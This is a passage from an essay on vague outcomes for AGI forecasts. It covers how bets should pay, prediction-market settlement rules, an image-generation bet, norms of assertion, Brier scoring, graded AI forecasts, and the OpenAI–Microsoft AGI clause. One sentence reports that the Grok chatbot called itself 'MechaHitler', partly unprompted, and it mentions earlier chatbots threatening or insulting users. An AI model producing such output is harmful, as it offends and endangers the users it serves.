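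The argument also doesn't settle how compound bets should pay. Milne requires only that the values of "A and B" and "A or B" have the same sum as the values of A and B. Suppose that "model 7,000 is AGI" and "the blackout was a catastrophe" are each true to degree 0.5, and that a $1 million contract pays in proportion to the truth of the two claims joined by "and". If "and" takes the lower of the two values, the contract pays $500,000. If it multiplies them, the contract pays $250,000. Under Łukasiewicz's stricter "and", which adds the values and subtracts 1, the contract pays nothing. All three rules meet Milne's requirement when each is paired with its own "or". The payout can therefore differ by $500,000 between versions of degree theory, unless the contract specifies the rule.

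Conditional bets give some reason to calculate the degree of truth of "A and B" by multiplying the degrees of A and B. An ordinary bet on a catastrophe *given* AGI is called off if there is no AGI. In Milne's version, the bet goes ahead to the degree that there is AGI. At a price of 0.20 and a stake of $100, if it is half true that there is AGI and half true that a catastrophe follows, the buyer gains 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) × $100 = $15, compared with $80 if both were fully true. Milne shows that such prices obey the usual laws of probability only if degrees are multiplied in this way. That counts against using the lower of the two degrees, the rule Smith prefers.

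### Prices and beliefs

Philosophers usually use Dutch book arguments for a more ambitious purpose, to show that some patterns of *belief* are irrational. These arguments rely on the assumption that a person's credence in a claim is her fair price for a $1 bet on it. Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022) argue in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books* that this assumption fails once a third truth value affects the payment.

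Hartry Field's rule gives the forecaster a credence of 0.40 in AGI and 0.35 in no AGI. If she sold a proportional contract on each claim at those prices, she would collect 75 cents and have to pay out $1 whatever happened, because each contract pays 50 cents in the borderline case. She has no reason to sell at those prices, however, so the guaranteed loss doesn't show that she is irrational. Her 0.40 is her credence that AGI will clearly arrive, and the contract also pays 50 cents in the borderline case, which she thinks is 25% likely. Gil Sanchez and colleagues similarly ask why somebody with a credence of 1/3 should accept 4 for a bet that pays 12 if a claim is true and 6 if it is half true.

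The payment isn't obvious from the logic either. They discuss three logics with the same tables for "and", "or" and "not", and a third truth value, which they call Other. One can argue that a bet on a claim with that value should pay nothing under the first logic, the full amount under the second and half under the third. These payments again give the forecaster prices of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.525.

Their first remedy is to assign a separate credence to each truth value, as the 40/25/35 forecast does. The fair price of a bet that pays half in the borderline case is then 0.525, which agrees with Milne. The objection therefore leaves Milne's result about prices largely intact, but it blocks the inference from the price to a single degree of belief.

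They also propose betting directly on truth values, with tickets like the two in the example above. These bets can reveal mistakes that proportional bets can't. In one of their examples, someone has a credence of 0.75 that a claim is fully true, but only 0.50 that "the claim or its negation" is fully true, with the other 0.50 on its being half true. Her second credence should be at least as high as her first, because the longer claim is fully true whenever the shorter one is. But the expected degree of truth is 0.75 for both, and no set of proportional bets can exploit the error. A bookmaker with truth-value tickets can sell her the first for 75 cents and buy the second from her for 50. She is then 25 cents down and can't win it back, because her ticket pays only if the bookmaker's does too.

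### What the platforms pay for

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, mostly avoid these questions by basing contracts on something other than whether AGI exists. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduces the rules of a contract on Kalshi, one of the two largest markets. The contract pays if any company officially and explicitly announces that it has achieved AGI. Claims of "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" systems don't count. At least two of the listed business news sources must have covered the company, so traders can't collect by registering a firm and announcing AGI themselves.

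Under this rule, a system's abilities don't affect the payout. The contract would pay if a well-known company made the announcement about model 1, but not if a company built model 500,000 and kept quiet. In June 2026 traders gave a 64% chance of a qualifying announcement before 2029. The Information once reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, its main rival, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI the next year. It also reported that traders on Manifold, which uses play money, thought AGI itself was equally likely to arise before or after 2036.

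Greg Brockman's remarks at the launch of GPT-6 Astra are a good test of Kalshi's wording. He offered "I think we're there" as a personal belief, and Siegler records him telling reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When they asked about a formal declaration, he didn't make one. These remarks shouldn't count as an official and explicit announcement that OpenAI has achieved AGI, although the headline on Constantin's report might have led a trader to expect a payout. Jensen Huang's "AGI has arrived" doesn't count either, because he didn't claim that Nvidia had achieved it.

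Other rules leave more room for argument. The one-sentence rule in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* requires only that OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI". Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* counted "statements from key executives" as official communications. That market concerned an earlier model, but if the same rule had applied to Astra, a president's "I think we're there" would have been a strong argument for paying out. "Officially announces" also has borderline cases, but fewer than "AGI" does, and a careful drafter can deal with most of them in a sentence or two.

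Metaculus, a forecasting site, asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so an announcement alone is not enough. On 26 October 2026, almost eight weeks after Astra's release, this question was still open, with a median forecast of November 2030. An easier question about a "weakly general" system was also open, with a median forecast of September 2027. Metaculus also has questions timed from the arrival of AGI, such as whether humans will be extinct five years later. A dispute about which system was the first AGI could move the closing date of such a question by years.

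On Manifold, the person who creates a market can settle it at a percentage. One market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, is a bet on whether the system that eventually satisfies Metaculus' criteria will really be AGI. It settles as No if the creator is comfortable calling the system AGI, and as Yes if the creator finds that absurd. If the creator is unsure or ambivalent, it may settle as "N/A", which cancels the bets, or at a percentage, probably the average from a poll of a couple of AI safety researchers.

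With such a poll, the researchers' theories of vagueness could affect the payment. Suppose the system is model 7,000 and the creator asks two researchers how confident they are that it is *not* AGI. An epistemicist might answer 50%. A follower of Field would answer 0%, and would also answer 0% if asked whether it *is* AGI. The average is 25%, so Yes pays 25 cents on the dollar and No pays 75. If the creator had asked the opposite question and paid No the average, Yes would have paid 75 cents and No 25. Asking the researchers to divide $1 between the two sides would avoid the problem.

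A borderline event outside AI led to an expensive betting dispute in 2026. During the Super Bowl halftime show, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics but had no microphone and didn't audibly sing. Traders had put more than $47.3 million into Kalshi's market on who would perform and over $10 million into a similar one on Polymarket. According to Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*, Polymarket counted her appearance as a performance and paid Yes, while Kalshi read its own terms more conservatively. At least one Kalshi trader complained to the federal regulator, Fortune (2026) reported. Millions of people had watched her, so the dispute was about what "perform" covered and who had the authority to decide.

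### Five pictures and three years

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander made a $100 bet with Vitor, one of his commenters, about AI image generators. OpenAI's newly released DALL-E 2 usually drew the right objects for a scene a user described, but often combined them wrongly. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix this within months, while Vitor thought a real solution would need something like an internal model of the world.

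They agreed on five scenes:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
- in digital art, a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- in 3D, an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

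On 1 June 2025 they would ask the best available model for ten images of each scene. Alexander would win if, for at least three scenes, at least one image was "correct in every particular". If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. He judged that Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball pictures right. Imagen would not generate people, so he had asked for robots instead. He admitted that the last picture was only "sort of an attempt" at a robot farmer, with a little hat, but he made allowances because the original bet hadn't asked for a robot. Another Google model, Parti, got two scenes right within the limit and a third in its eleventh image, one more than the bet allowed.

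Alexander's readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture, but they split five to five on the best llama. In the basketball pictures, not one rater could see a farmer, and the setting didn't strike them as a cathedral interior. The ball was usually closer to orange than to red. Surge concluded that only the cat clearly passed, and Alexander agreed to wait.

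Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, tested newer models in January 2024 and passed only the cat and farmer scenes. He wrote in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that the colour of the basketball was still the biggest issue with the farmer scene, and that even the red balls could have been "more obviously red". *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, gave a newer Google model four out of five. Alexander gave a set of the same model's pictures three that December, but he couldn't reach Chen for confirmation and let the bet run to its deadline.

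On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won and explained that he was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* says that Vitor owes $100.

### Where the trouble came from

The boundary between red and orange is a standard example of vagueness, and it came up in every round of judging from 2022 on, but it never decided the result. In 2022 the basketball scene would have failed even with a bright red ball, because the raters saw no farmer and no cathedral. In 2025 the requirement of three scenes out of five left a useful margin, since Alexander would still have had four if Gwern had called the ball orange. "Alexander won" was true on every sharpening of "red", so people who hold any of the four theories could accept the verdict.

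The llama was closer, but the five raters who rejected it gave different reasons. Some thought the object near its tail was a globe rather than a bell, or that the robot might be holding it, so they were disagreeing about what the picture showed. Others thought the rider looked more like a teenager than a child, which is a case of vagueness. A rule that paid Alexander half for the llama because half of the raters accepted it would have combined both kinds of objection into one number and treated that number as a degree of truth.

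The bet's wording "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat" was also ambiguous, because either the man or the cat could be wearing the hat. Surge's raters noticed this, and it affected how they compared Imagen with DALL-E 2, but they generally took the hat to be the cat's. Rewording the prompt could have removed this ambiguity entirely, but not the vagueness of "red".

Most of the trouble in 2022 came from judging some images more strictly than others and from the switch to robots, which the original terms didn't cover. In the same post where Alexander made allowances for Imagen's farmer, he refused to credit DALL-E 2 with a farmer standing in front of a cathedral rather than inside it, and said he was being unkind. A contextualist would recognise the shifting standard, and Vitor might have pointed out that it became more lenient just when $100 depended on it. The obvious remedy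 was a judge with no stake in the outcome, and once Chen and Gwern took over, nobody needed a theory of "red" or "farmer" to settle the bet.

Naming a judge didn't make the outcome easy to predict. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". Forecasters put the chance at 90%, but the answer was No. They may have judged the models well but misjudged how strict Chen would be.

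Gwern's verdict settled who owed the $100, but not the question that had led Alexander and Vitor to bet. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had good grounds for saying he had won on the bet's specific terms, but objected to the suggestion that AI had therefore mastered composition. Alexander himself reported that 4o still couldn't quite draw a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper, with a basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key.

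## What may a forecaster say, and how should she be scored, after a borderline outcome?

Suppose a forecaster, Nadia, said in 2026 that there was an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. The deadline has passed, the best system is model 7,000, and a journalist who hasn't seen its logs asks Nadia whether she was right. Let "I was right" mean that AGI arrived by the deadline, and "I was wrong" mean that it didn't. People do talk about forecasts this way, although one outcome can't show that an 80% forecast was right or wrong, because anyone who gives 80% expects to be surprised one time in five.

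She could also say "I don't know" or "It's a borderline case." Which answer is proper depends on both the correct theory of vagueness and the correct norm of assertion, a rule about when people may state something as fact.

### Three norms

Timothy Williamson argues that one may assert something only if one knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* gives some of the evidence. A speaker who answers a challenge with "I don't know" or "Probably" seems to be retreating from what she said. If epistemicism is true, there is a fact about whether model 7,000 is AGI, but Nadia can't know it. Under Williamson's norm, she may then say neither that she was right nor that she was wrong.

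A supervaluationist might prefer a norm of clear truth, under which people may assert only what is true on every sharpening. A degree theorist might ask people to sound only as confident as their claims are true. Under that norm, Nadia would need a hedge such as "sort of", because "I was right" is true to degree 0.5.

| Nadia says | Knowledge norm, with epistemicism | Norm of clear truth, with supervaluationism | Degree norm, with the usual rules |
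|---|---|---|---|
| "I was right" | No | No | Only with a hedge |
| "I was wrong" | No | No | Only with a hedge |
| "I was right or I was wrong" | Yes | Yes | Only with a hedge |
| "I don't know" | Yes | Yes, if nobody can know the answer | Yes |
| "It's a borderline case" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anyone who accepts Williamson's norm can reach the first two verdicts in its column without being an epistemicist. Schiffer's *Philosophical and Jurisprudential Issues of Vagueness* (2015) lists "platitudes" that nearly all theorists accept, including that nobody can know whether a vague term applies in a borderline case.

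The norm of clear truth lets Nadia make some useful comparisons. If her rival Owen gave AGI only a 20% chance, she may say "One of us was right and the other was wrong", because that is true wherever the line for AGI falls. The degree norm also lets her say "I was right and I was wrong" with a hedge, because degree theory's usual rules make some contradictions half true. This fits the way people say "I was and I wasn't".

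A contextualist would tell Nadia to say whose standard for AGI she is using. If model 7,000 is borderline by that standard, she can say so, which all three norms allow. *Classicism and Indeterminacy* (Williams 2011) points out that "It's a borderline case" is a relevant response to a yes-or-no question, just as "There's a 50/50 chance" is. "It's contingent whether model 7,000 is AGI" would also be true, but it wouldn't answer the journalist's question.

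### Hoots, yelps and silence

"I don't know" passes all three norms, but *Vagueness Without Ignorance* (Dorr 2003) argues that it is misleading in a borderline case. The argument starts with two explorers who search a jungle separately for fruit trees and can make only two sounds, a hoot and a yelp. A hoot makes the listener think it more likely that the other explorer has found a tree with a lot of fruit, and a yelp makes him think it more likely that the tree has little. Neither sound has a cutoff, because the listener never finds one number of fruit much more likely than the next. An explorer who finds a middling tree will mislead her partner whichever sound she makes, even if she has counted every fruit. But she has to make one, or he won't know that she has found a tree.

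Now suppose that he can see her reach a tree but can't see how much fruit is on it. She is tempted to stay silent when the tree is middling. He realises this, so he starts to take silence to mean that the tree is middling and a hoot or a yelp to mean that it isn't. Hooting at a middling tree then becomes even more misleading, which gives her a stronger reason to keep quiet. When she finds a tree with 65 fruit, she says nothing, although she knows everything relevant about the tree.

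An English speaker who is asked about a borderline case has better options than silence. Suppose she can see that a glass is between 60% and 70% full, and the person asking can't see it. If he asks whether it is at least 65% full, "I don't know" is the right answer. But if he asks whether it is *pretty* full, that answer wrongly suggests that she can't see the glass well. She should say something like "It's around two-thirds full" or "It's a borderline case."

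The same goes for Nadia. If she tells the journalist that AGI arrived, he may picture systems that run for months without help, and if she says it didn't, he may picture systems that need help every hour. "I don't know" suggests that she hasn't read the logs. Her best answer is that the best system works for nearly five days before a person has to step in. In a note, Dorr observes that "Yes, it's about two-thirds full" and "No, it's about two-thirds full" both sound more or less acceptable. Nadia could also begin with either "yes" or "no", as long as she then gave the number.

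"I was right or I was wrong" has a different problem. Dorr thinks that such sentences are true but that speakers avoid them because they invite the question "Which?" If Nadia hadn't read the logs, she could answer "I don't know", and the sentence would sound natural. In Dorr's own example, scientists perform an autopsy on an alien and find that its eyes are sensitive to unusually long wavelengths. They don't know the colour of the alien's sun, so they can say that it must be red or orange.

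An epistemicist can accept all this as advice about what to say, since true statements often mislead, as "There is water in the glass" does when there are only a few drops. The disagreement is over whether "I don't know" is *true*. Dorr accepts that in a borderline case the glass is either pretty full or not, but he finds it repugnant to common sense that it is one or the other and no human being can know which. He therefore refuses to accept that nobody can know. He says instead that it is indeterminate whether the person looking at the glass knows that it is pretty full.

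Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, makes a related point about Williamson's argument that we must be ignorant of something in a borderline case. Dorr says Williamson assumes that his opponents must deny that the borderline claim is true or false, and doesn't consider that they might instead deny that we lack the knowledge. If Dorr is right, "I don't know" isn't clearly true when Nadia says it, so the norm of clear truth rules it out. An epistemicist will reply that what Dorr finds repugnant is the hidden boundary again, which is hard to believe in but may exist. The theories therefore disagree about what Nadia may say, but the disagreement would affect only conversations in which "I don't know" wouldn't mislead anyone, such as one among people who have all read the logs, and those people would have little reason to ask her.

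### Opinions in borderline cases

Verdict Exclusion is the thesis that no verdict about a borderline case can be knowledge. Schiffer accepts it, but Wright, in *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases*, thinks we should be agnostic about it. Wright starts from how people treat one another's opinions. If somebody calls a patch between red and orange "red", nobody concludes that she has bad eyesight or doesn't understand the word. She is entitled to her opinion as long as it is sincere. Wright argues that if we knew such opinions could never be knowledge, it would be irrational to form them. On this liberal view, Nadia may say she was right if the logs incline her to think so, and Owen may say she was wrong.

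One of Schiffer's two arguments for Verdict Exclusion appeals to what he considers a platitude, that people can know only what is determinately true. Wright replies that this is a platitude only if "determinately" just adds emphasis, like "indeed". In that sense, saying that a borderline claim is neither determinately true nor determinately false means that it is neither true nor false, which Schiffer doesn't believe.

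In Schiffer's other argument, a person holds a red-orange ball in perfect light and can't imagine what else she could learn that would tell her whether it is red, so it seems that nobody could know. Wright answers that she would also need to know that her present evidence isn't enough. If the same look at the ball had inclined her slightly towards "red", she would have thought that people with no opinion were drawing too little from the evidence, and she can't show that this would have been a mistake. Nadia is in the same position with the logs. She can't think of any further test that would settle the question, but it doesn't follow that a colleague who reads the logs and says "AGI" has gone beyond the evidence.

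Wright also argues against Verdict Exclusion. For words such as "bald" and "red", it is plausible that if the word applies to something, somebody could find that out, and likewise if it doesn't. Baldness that nobody could detect even in principle makes little sense. But if nobody can know whether a borderline man is bald, these principles imply that he isn't bald and that he isn't not bald, which is a contradiction. This is a good reason to doubt that Verdict Exclusion holds for every vague term. The argument has less force for "AGI", because one can't see just by looking whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and Wright allows that the principles may fail for some vague terms.

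Rosenkranz argues that the liberal view undermines itself. Suppose we know neither that Nadia's opinion falls short of knowledge nor that Owen's does. If we knew that model 7,000 was AGI, we could infer that Owen's opinion was false and so not knowledge, which contradicts our supposition. So we don't know that it is AGI, and by the same reasoning we don't know that it isn't. This seems to be just Verdict Exclusion applied to this case.

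Wright responds by distinguishing knowing something from being in a position to *claim* to know it. Somebody who has carefully counted the marbles in a large bag may know how many there are. If a friend reminds him that careful counts sometimes go wrong, he may stop claiming to know, but he needn't admit that he doesn't know. Rosenkranz's argument then shows only that nobody is in a position to claim knowledge in a borderline case, which Wright accepts. Nadia can say "I'd call it AGI, so I think I was right", but not "I know I was right." Her opinion might satisfy Williamson's norm, though she couldn't claim that it did.

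If the logs don't incline her either way, she is in what *On Being in a Quandary* (Wright 2001) calls a quandary. She doesn't know whether she was right, doesn't know of any way to find out, doesn't know that there is one, and doesn't know that it is possible to know. Wright doesn't add that she knows that knowing is impossible, because that would bring back Verdict Exclusion. *On what it is to be in a quandary* (Greenough 2009) raises several problems for this account. Greenough prefers a simpler version, which doesn't require that a borderline verdict might, for all anyone knows, be knowledge.

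Williams gives both forecasters a weaker kind of permission. Nobody can criticise either forecaster from a neutral position, as with the ministers who spent either $30 billion or nothing. Williams compares this to decriminalising something without making it legal. But even if Nadia is entitled to her opinion, nobody else has to use it to grade her, and she has an obvious interest in the grade.

### A decision nobody has made

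John MacFarlane treats Nadia's verdict as partly a proposal. His evidence in *Indeterminacy as Indecision* (2020) is what sounds natural to say. If everybody knows Miguel's height and he is borderline tall, "Miguel might be tall" sounds odd, but "We could count Miguel as tall" sounds fine. If people can only estimate a pole's height, "Miguel might be taller than that pole" sounds fine, but "We could count Miguel as taller than that pole" sounds odd. MacFarlane concludes that people who hesitate over a borderline case are undecided about where to draw the line, not uncertain about a fact.

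What Nadia does by saying "AGI has arrived" then depends on what her listeners already accept. If they know that the best system runs for 7,000 minutes, she is proposing that they draw the line no higher than that. If they don't know how long it runs but have agreed on a line of one week, she is telling them, falsely, that it runs for at least a week. If they neither know how long it runs nor have agreed on a line, she is asking them to accept that wherever they draw the line, the best system will be past it. The line can move during a conversation, as contextualists say, but on MacFarlane's account the content of her claim stays the same.

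When Nadia tells colleagues who have read the logs that she was right, she is therefore proposing a use of "AGI" that would improve her own record. They can reject this use even if they find no mistake in how she read the logs. This seems a better reason to have someone else grade her than suspicion of dishonesty.

MacFarlane also denies that a borderline claim has a single probability while people haven't decided where to draw the line. If Nadia thinks there is an 80% chance that people will eventually count model 7,000 as AGI, it doesn't follow that the model is 80% likely to be AGI. MacFarlane gives the example of Mary, who would prefer to live in the city if she devotes her life to the arts and in the country if she devotes it to farming. Even if she is 80% likely to choose the arts, it is not 80% likely that she prefers the city *now*, because she hasn't yet formed a preference. For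 the same reason, it would be senseless to bet on whether model 7,000 is AGI, though people could bet on where the line will be drawn.

An epistemicist might explain the evidence about Miguel as Dorr does, by saying that "might be tall" is misleading but not false, because it suggests that the speaker doesn't know Miguel's height. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why "We could count him as tall" sounds natural. In any case, the problem affects few ordinary forecasts. MacFarlane readily gives more than a 50% chance that a hotel lobby will contain some soft chairs, because moving the line for "soft" would hardly change the figure.

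MacFarlane accepts that people sometimes have good reason to draw a sharp line. British mapmakers had to label every rise as a hill or a mountain, so they drew the line at 1,000 feet. In one film, villagers near Cardiff carry material up a hill called the Garth to raise it above that height. A forecasting site also has reason to draw a sharp line, because it needs an outcome to record.

### The Brier score

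The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Nadia's forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the site records a yes and 0.8² = 0.64 if it records a no.

For an epistemicist, one of these is the score she deserves, and nobody can know which. Let *p* be her forecast and *d* the probability that the true answer is yes. Her expected score is

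*d*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *d*)*p*²
= *p*² − 2*pd* + *d*
= (*p* − *d*)² + *d*(1 − *d*).

With *p* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.5, this is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, halfway between 0.04 and 0.64. A supervaluationist would score Nadia's forecast at 0.04 on half of the sharpenings and 0.64 on the other half, and could also average the two scores to get 0.34. But a degree theorist can treat *d* as the degree of truth and record the outcome as 0.5, which gives Nadia a score of (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09.

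The difference between 0.34 and 0.09 is *d*(1 − *d*), which doesn't depend on the forecast, so it adds the same 0.25 to everybody's score. Owen, who gave 20%, also scores 0.34 or 0.09. Somebody who gave 60% scores 0.26 or 0.01, so beats them both by 0.08 on either method. If everyone answers the same questions and uses the same *d*, epistemicists and degree theorists will rank the forecasters in the same order.

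Two ways of scoring a borderline outcome may rank forecasters differently when forecasters choose their own questions. Suppose lower scores are better, and Nadia averages 0.15 on nine other questions, while Priya, who never answered the one about AGI, averages 0.16 on hers. If one method gives Nadia 0.34 for the AGI question, her average rises to 0.169 and Priya is ahead. If the other gives her 0.09, her average falls to 0.144 and Nadia stays ahead. A forecasting site could avoid this by comparing two forecasters only on questions they both answered.

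The choice of *d* matters more, because a disagreement about how close model 7,000 came to AGI can reverse the ranking on a single question. If the site puts *d* at 0.7 and records that as the outcome, Nadia scores 0.01 and Owen 0.25. If the site puts it at 0.3, their scores swap. Epistemicists and degree theorists who use the same *d* would still rank the two forecasters the same way, since adding *d*(1 − *d*) to both scores wouldn't change who wins.

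Many platforms would annul the question. Nobody then has to choose *d*, but the site also gets no information about who forecast well. Somebody who gave AGI a 99% chance would avoid a score of 0.24, and somebody who expected a system just like model 7,000 would get no credit.

Annulment can also change a careful person's best forecast. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to clear AGI, an 89% chance to model 7,000 and a 1% chance to a system that clearly isn't AGI. If the site will record 0.5 for model 7,000, her best forecast is 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.5 = 0.545. If the site will annul the question instead, only the two clear outcomes count, and her best forecast is 0.10/0.11, or about 0.91.

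### How people have graded AI forecasts

Graders who publish their verdicts often use a category between right and wrong. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next year as hits, partials or misses. It never edits the original wording, and it publishes a reason for every verdict. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The ten from 2025 include two hits, five partials and three misses.

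The table shows how the success rate changes with the treatment of partials.

| A partial counts as | All 69 predictions | The ten from 2025 | The eight from 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss | 48% | 20% | 38% |
| Half a hit | 57% | 45% | 44% |
| Nothing, as if annulled | 59% | 40% | 43% |
| A hit | 67% | 70% | 50% |

The success rate for 2025 is anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how partials are counted. Whether the 2025 predictions did better or worse than those from 2018 also depends on this. Since the writers grade themselves, they advise readers to treat partials with suspicion.

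Most of these partials were probably not borderline cases. The State of AI Report defines a partial as a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as the size of the event. One prediction was that opposition to data centres would become a campaign issue and affect the 2026 election results. It got a partial for the part about campaigning alone. A prediction that two things will happen is false on all four theories if one of them clearly doesn't. Half credit can be a sensible reward for coming close, but the 57% is not an average degree of truth.

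The AI Futures Project graded its detailed 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, differently, by comparing the speed of AI progress with the speed the scenario predicted. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. With this method, graders don't have to decide whether 74.5% was close enough.

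Scoring progress as a percentage of the predicted pace still requires choices. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the originally published graph, which contained an error, but 104% when measured against the trajectory the model should have produced. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, while grouping them by category first gave 58% to 66%.

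The AI Futures Project graded its other predictions in words such as "seems fairly accurate". One prediction came close to a true borderline case. The scenario said that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as some in 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users, unless a user deliberately provoked the chatbot. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed and partly on its own. The graders wrote that it was unclear how far this should count and explained why, which is the kind of answer Dorr recommends.

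*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) covers eight predictions from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In mid-2026 it listed three as on track, one as wrong, two as open (including AGI by 2027) and two as too early to grade. When a prediction was ambiguous, the grader used the meaning that a careful reader would have given it in 2024. A contextualist should approve of this rule because it stops the standard from shifting after the fact.

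The one "wrong" verdict was for the claim that open-source models would fade and American companies would keep a lasting advantage. Open models were by then three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. A commenter thought this was a miss but not a clear miss. The grader replied that the forecast could be wrong about open models fading while the question of a lasting advantage was still undecided. Much of their dispute therefore came from combining two predictions in one, though "fade" has borderline cases too. The grader had also stated in advance that the verdict would go back to "open" if the gap grew to more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

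### Forecasting in three parts

These graders had to sort out borderline outcomes afterwards. Forecasters could instead say beforehand how likely a borderline outcome is.

Suppose Nadia's 80% meant that she gave 80% to clear AGI, 20% to clearly no AGI and nothing to a borderline case. Another forecaster, Sana, gave 60% to clear AGI and 40% to a borderline case like model 7,000. If the borderline case counts as half, Sana's single number is also 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80. She gets the same Brier score as Nadia, although she thought a borderline case was quite likely and Nadia ruled it out.

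If they had published all three numbers, the site could have added up the squared errors for the three outcomes, counting the one that happened as 1 and the others as 0. For model 7,000, Nadia would score 0.8² + 1² + 0.2² = 1.68, and Sana would score 0.6² + 0.6² + 0² = 0.72. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2.

One drawback is that it ignores the order of the outcomes. If there were clearly no AGI, a forecaster certain of a borderline case would score 2, and so would one certain of clear AGI, although the first forecast was closer. The site can fix this by asking two yes-or-no questions: will any system be clearly AGI, and will any system be at least a borderline case? With model 7,000, the answers are no and yes. Nadia gave 80% to both, so she scores 0.64 and 0.04, a total of 0.68. Sana gave 60% and 100%, so she scores 0.36 and 0, a total of 0.36. If there were clearly no AGI, the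 forecaster certain of a borderline case would now score 1, and the one certain of clear AGI would still score 2.

People who hold any of the four theories can use this method, and nobody has to choose *d*. Forecasters can't improve their expected scores by giving the middle category more probability than they believe it has, because with squared errors they do best by reporting their actual probabilities.

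The main difficulty is that "clearly AGI" has borderline cases of its own, which gives people two boundaries to dispute instead of one. The site would need a settlement rule. It could ask ten judges whether the system is AGI and treat the outcome as clear only if at least nine agree. This is better than asking them whether the system is a borderline case, since Wright thinks no case obliges a competent judge to withhold a verdict. The judges should also give their reasons, as Surge's raters did for the llama, so the site can tell whether they disagree about the meaning of "AGI" or about what the system can do.

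A three-part forecast would also make it easier for Nadia to answer the journalist. She had given a borderline case zero probability, and model 7,000 is one, so she could say without hedging that she hadn't seen it coming.

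## What happens to a contract that depends on whether AGI has been reached?

A company that has promised to pay another until AGI arrives must either pay or not pay each month, even when it is unclear whether AGI has arrived, whereas a forecasting site can annul a question if the outcome is borderline. OpenAI and Microsoft worked for years under terms that would change once OpenAI reached AGI. By 2025 these terms affected about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

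### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In July 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its preferred partner for commercialising "pre-AGI technologies". The announcement included no test for where "pre-AGI" ended. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology.

The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, used the definition of AGI quoted earlier, and the 36-page contract that the companies signed in 2019 used almost the same wording. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

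OpenAI's website once also said that the company's board would apply the definition. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the sentence "The board determines when we've attained AGI" and adds that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms excluded AGI. The passage no longer appears in OpenAI's *Our structure*.

The best-known version of the definition comes from the press rather than from either company. In December 2024, The Information described documents that OpenAI had given investors about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. According to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this profit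 test was added to the older definition, so a very lucrative system that couldn't do most valuable work would still not have been AGI. People often leave this out and repeat the $100 billion figure as if it were the whole definition. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports a similar figure from Microsoft's planning documents, but as a goal for the investment rather than a definition of AGI.

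The companies later came into conflict over the clause. OODA Loop reported that OpenAI executives believed they would soon be able to declare AGI, that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted anyone could reach it, and that Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. According to Fortune (2025), people saw the power to declare AGI as leverage that OpenAI could use to end or change Microsoft's rights.

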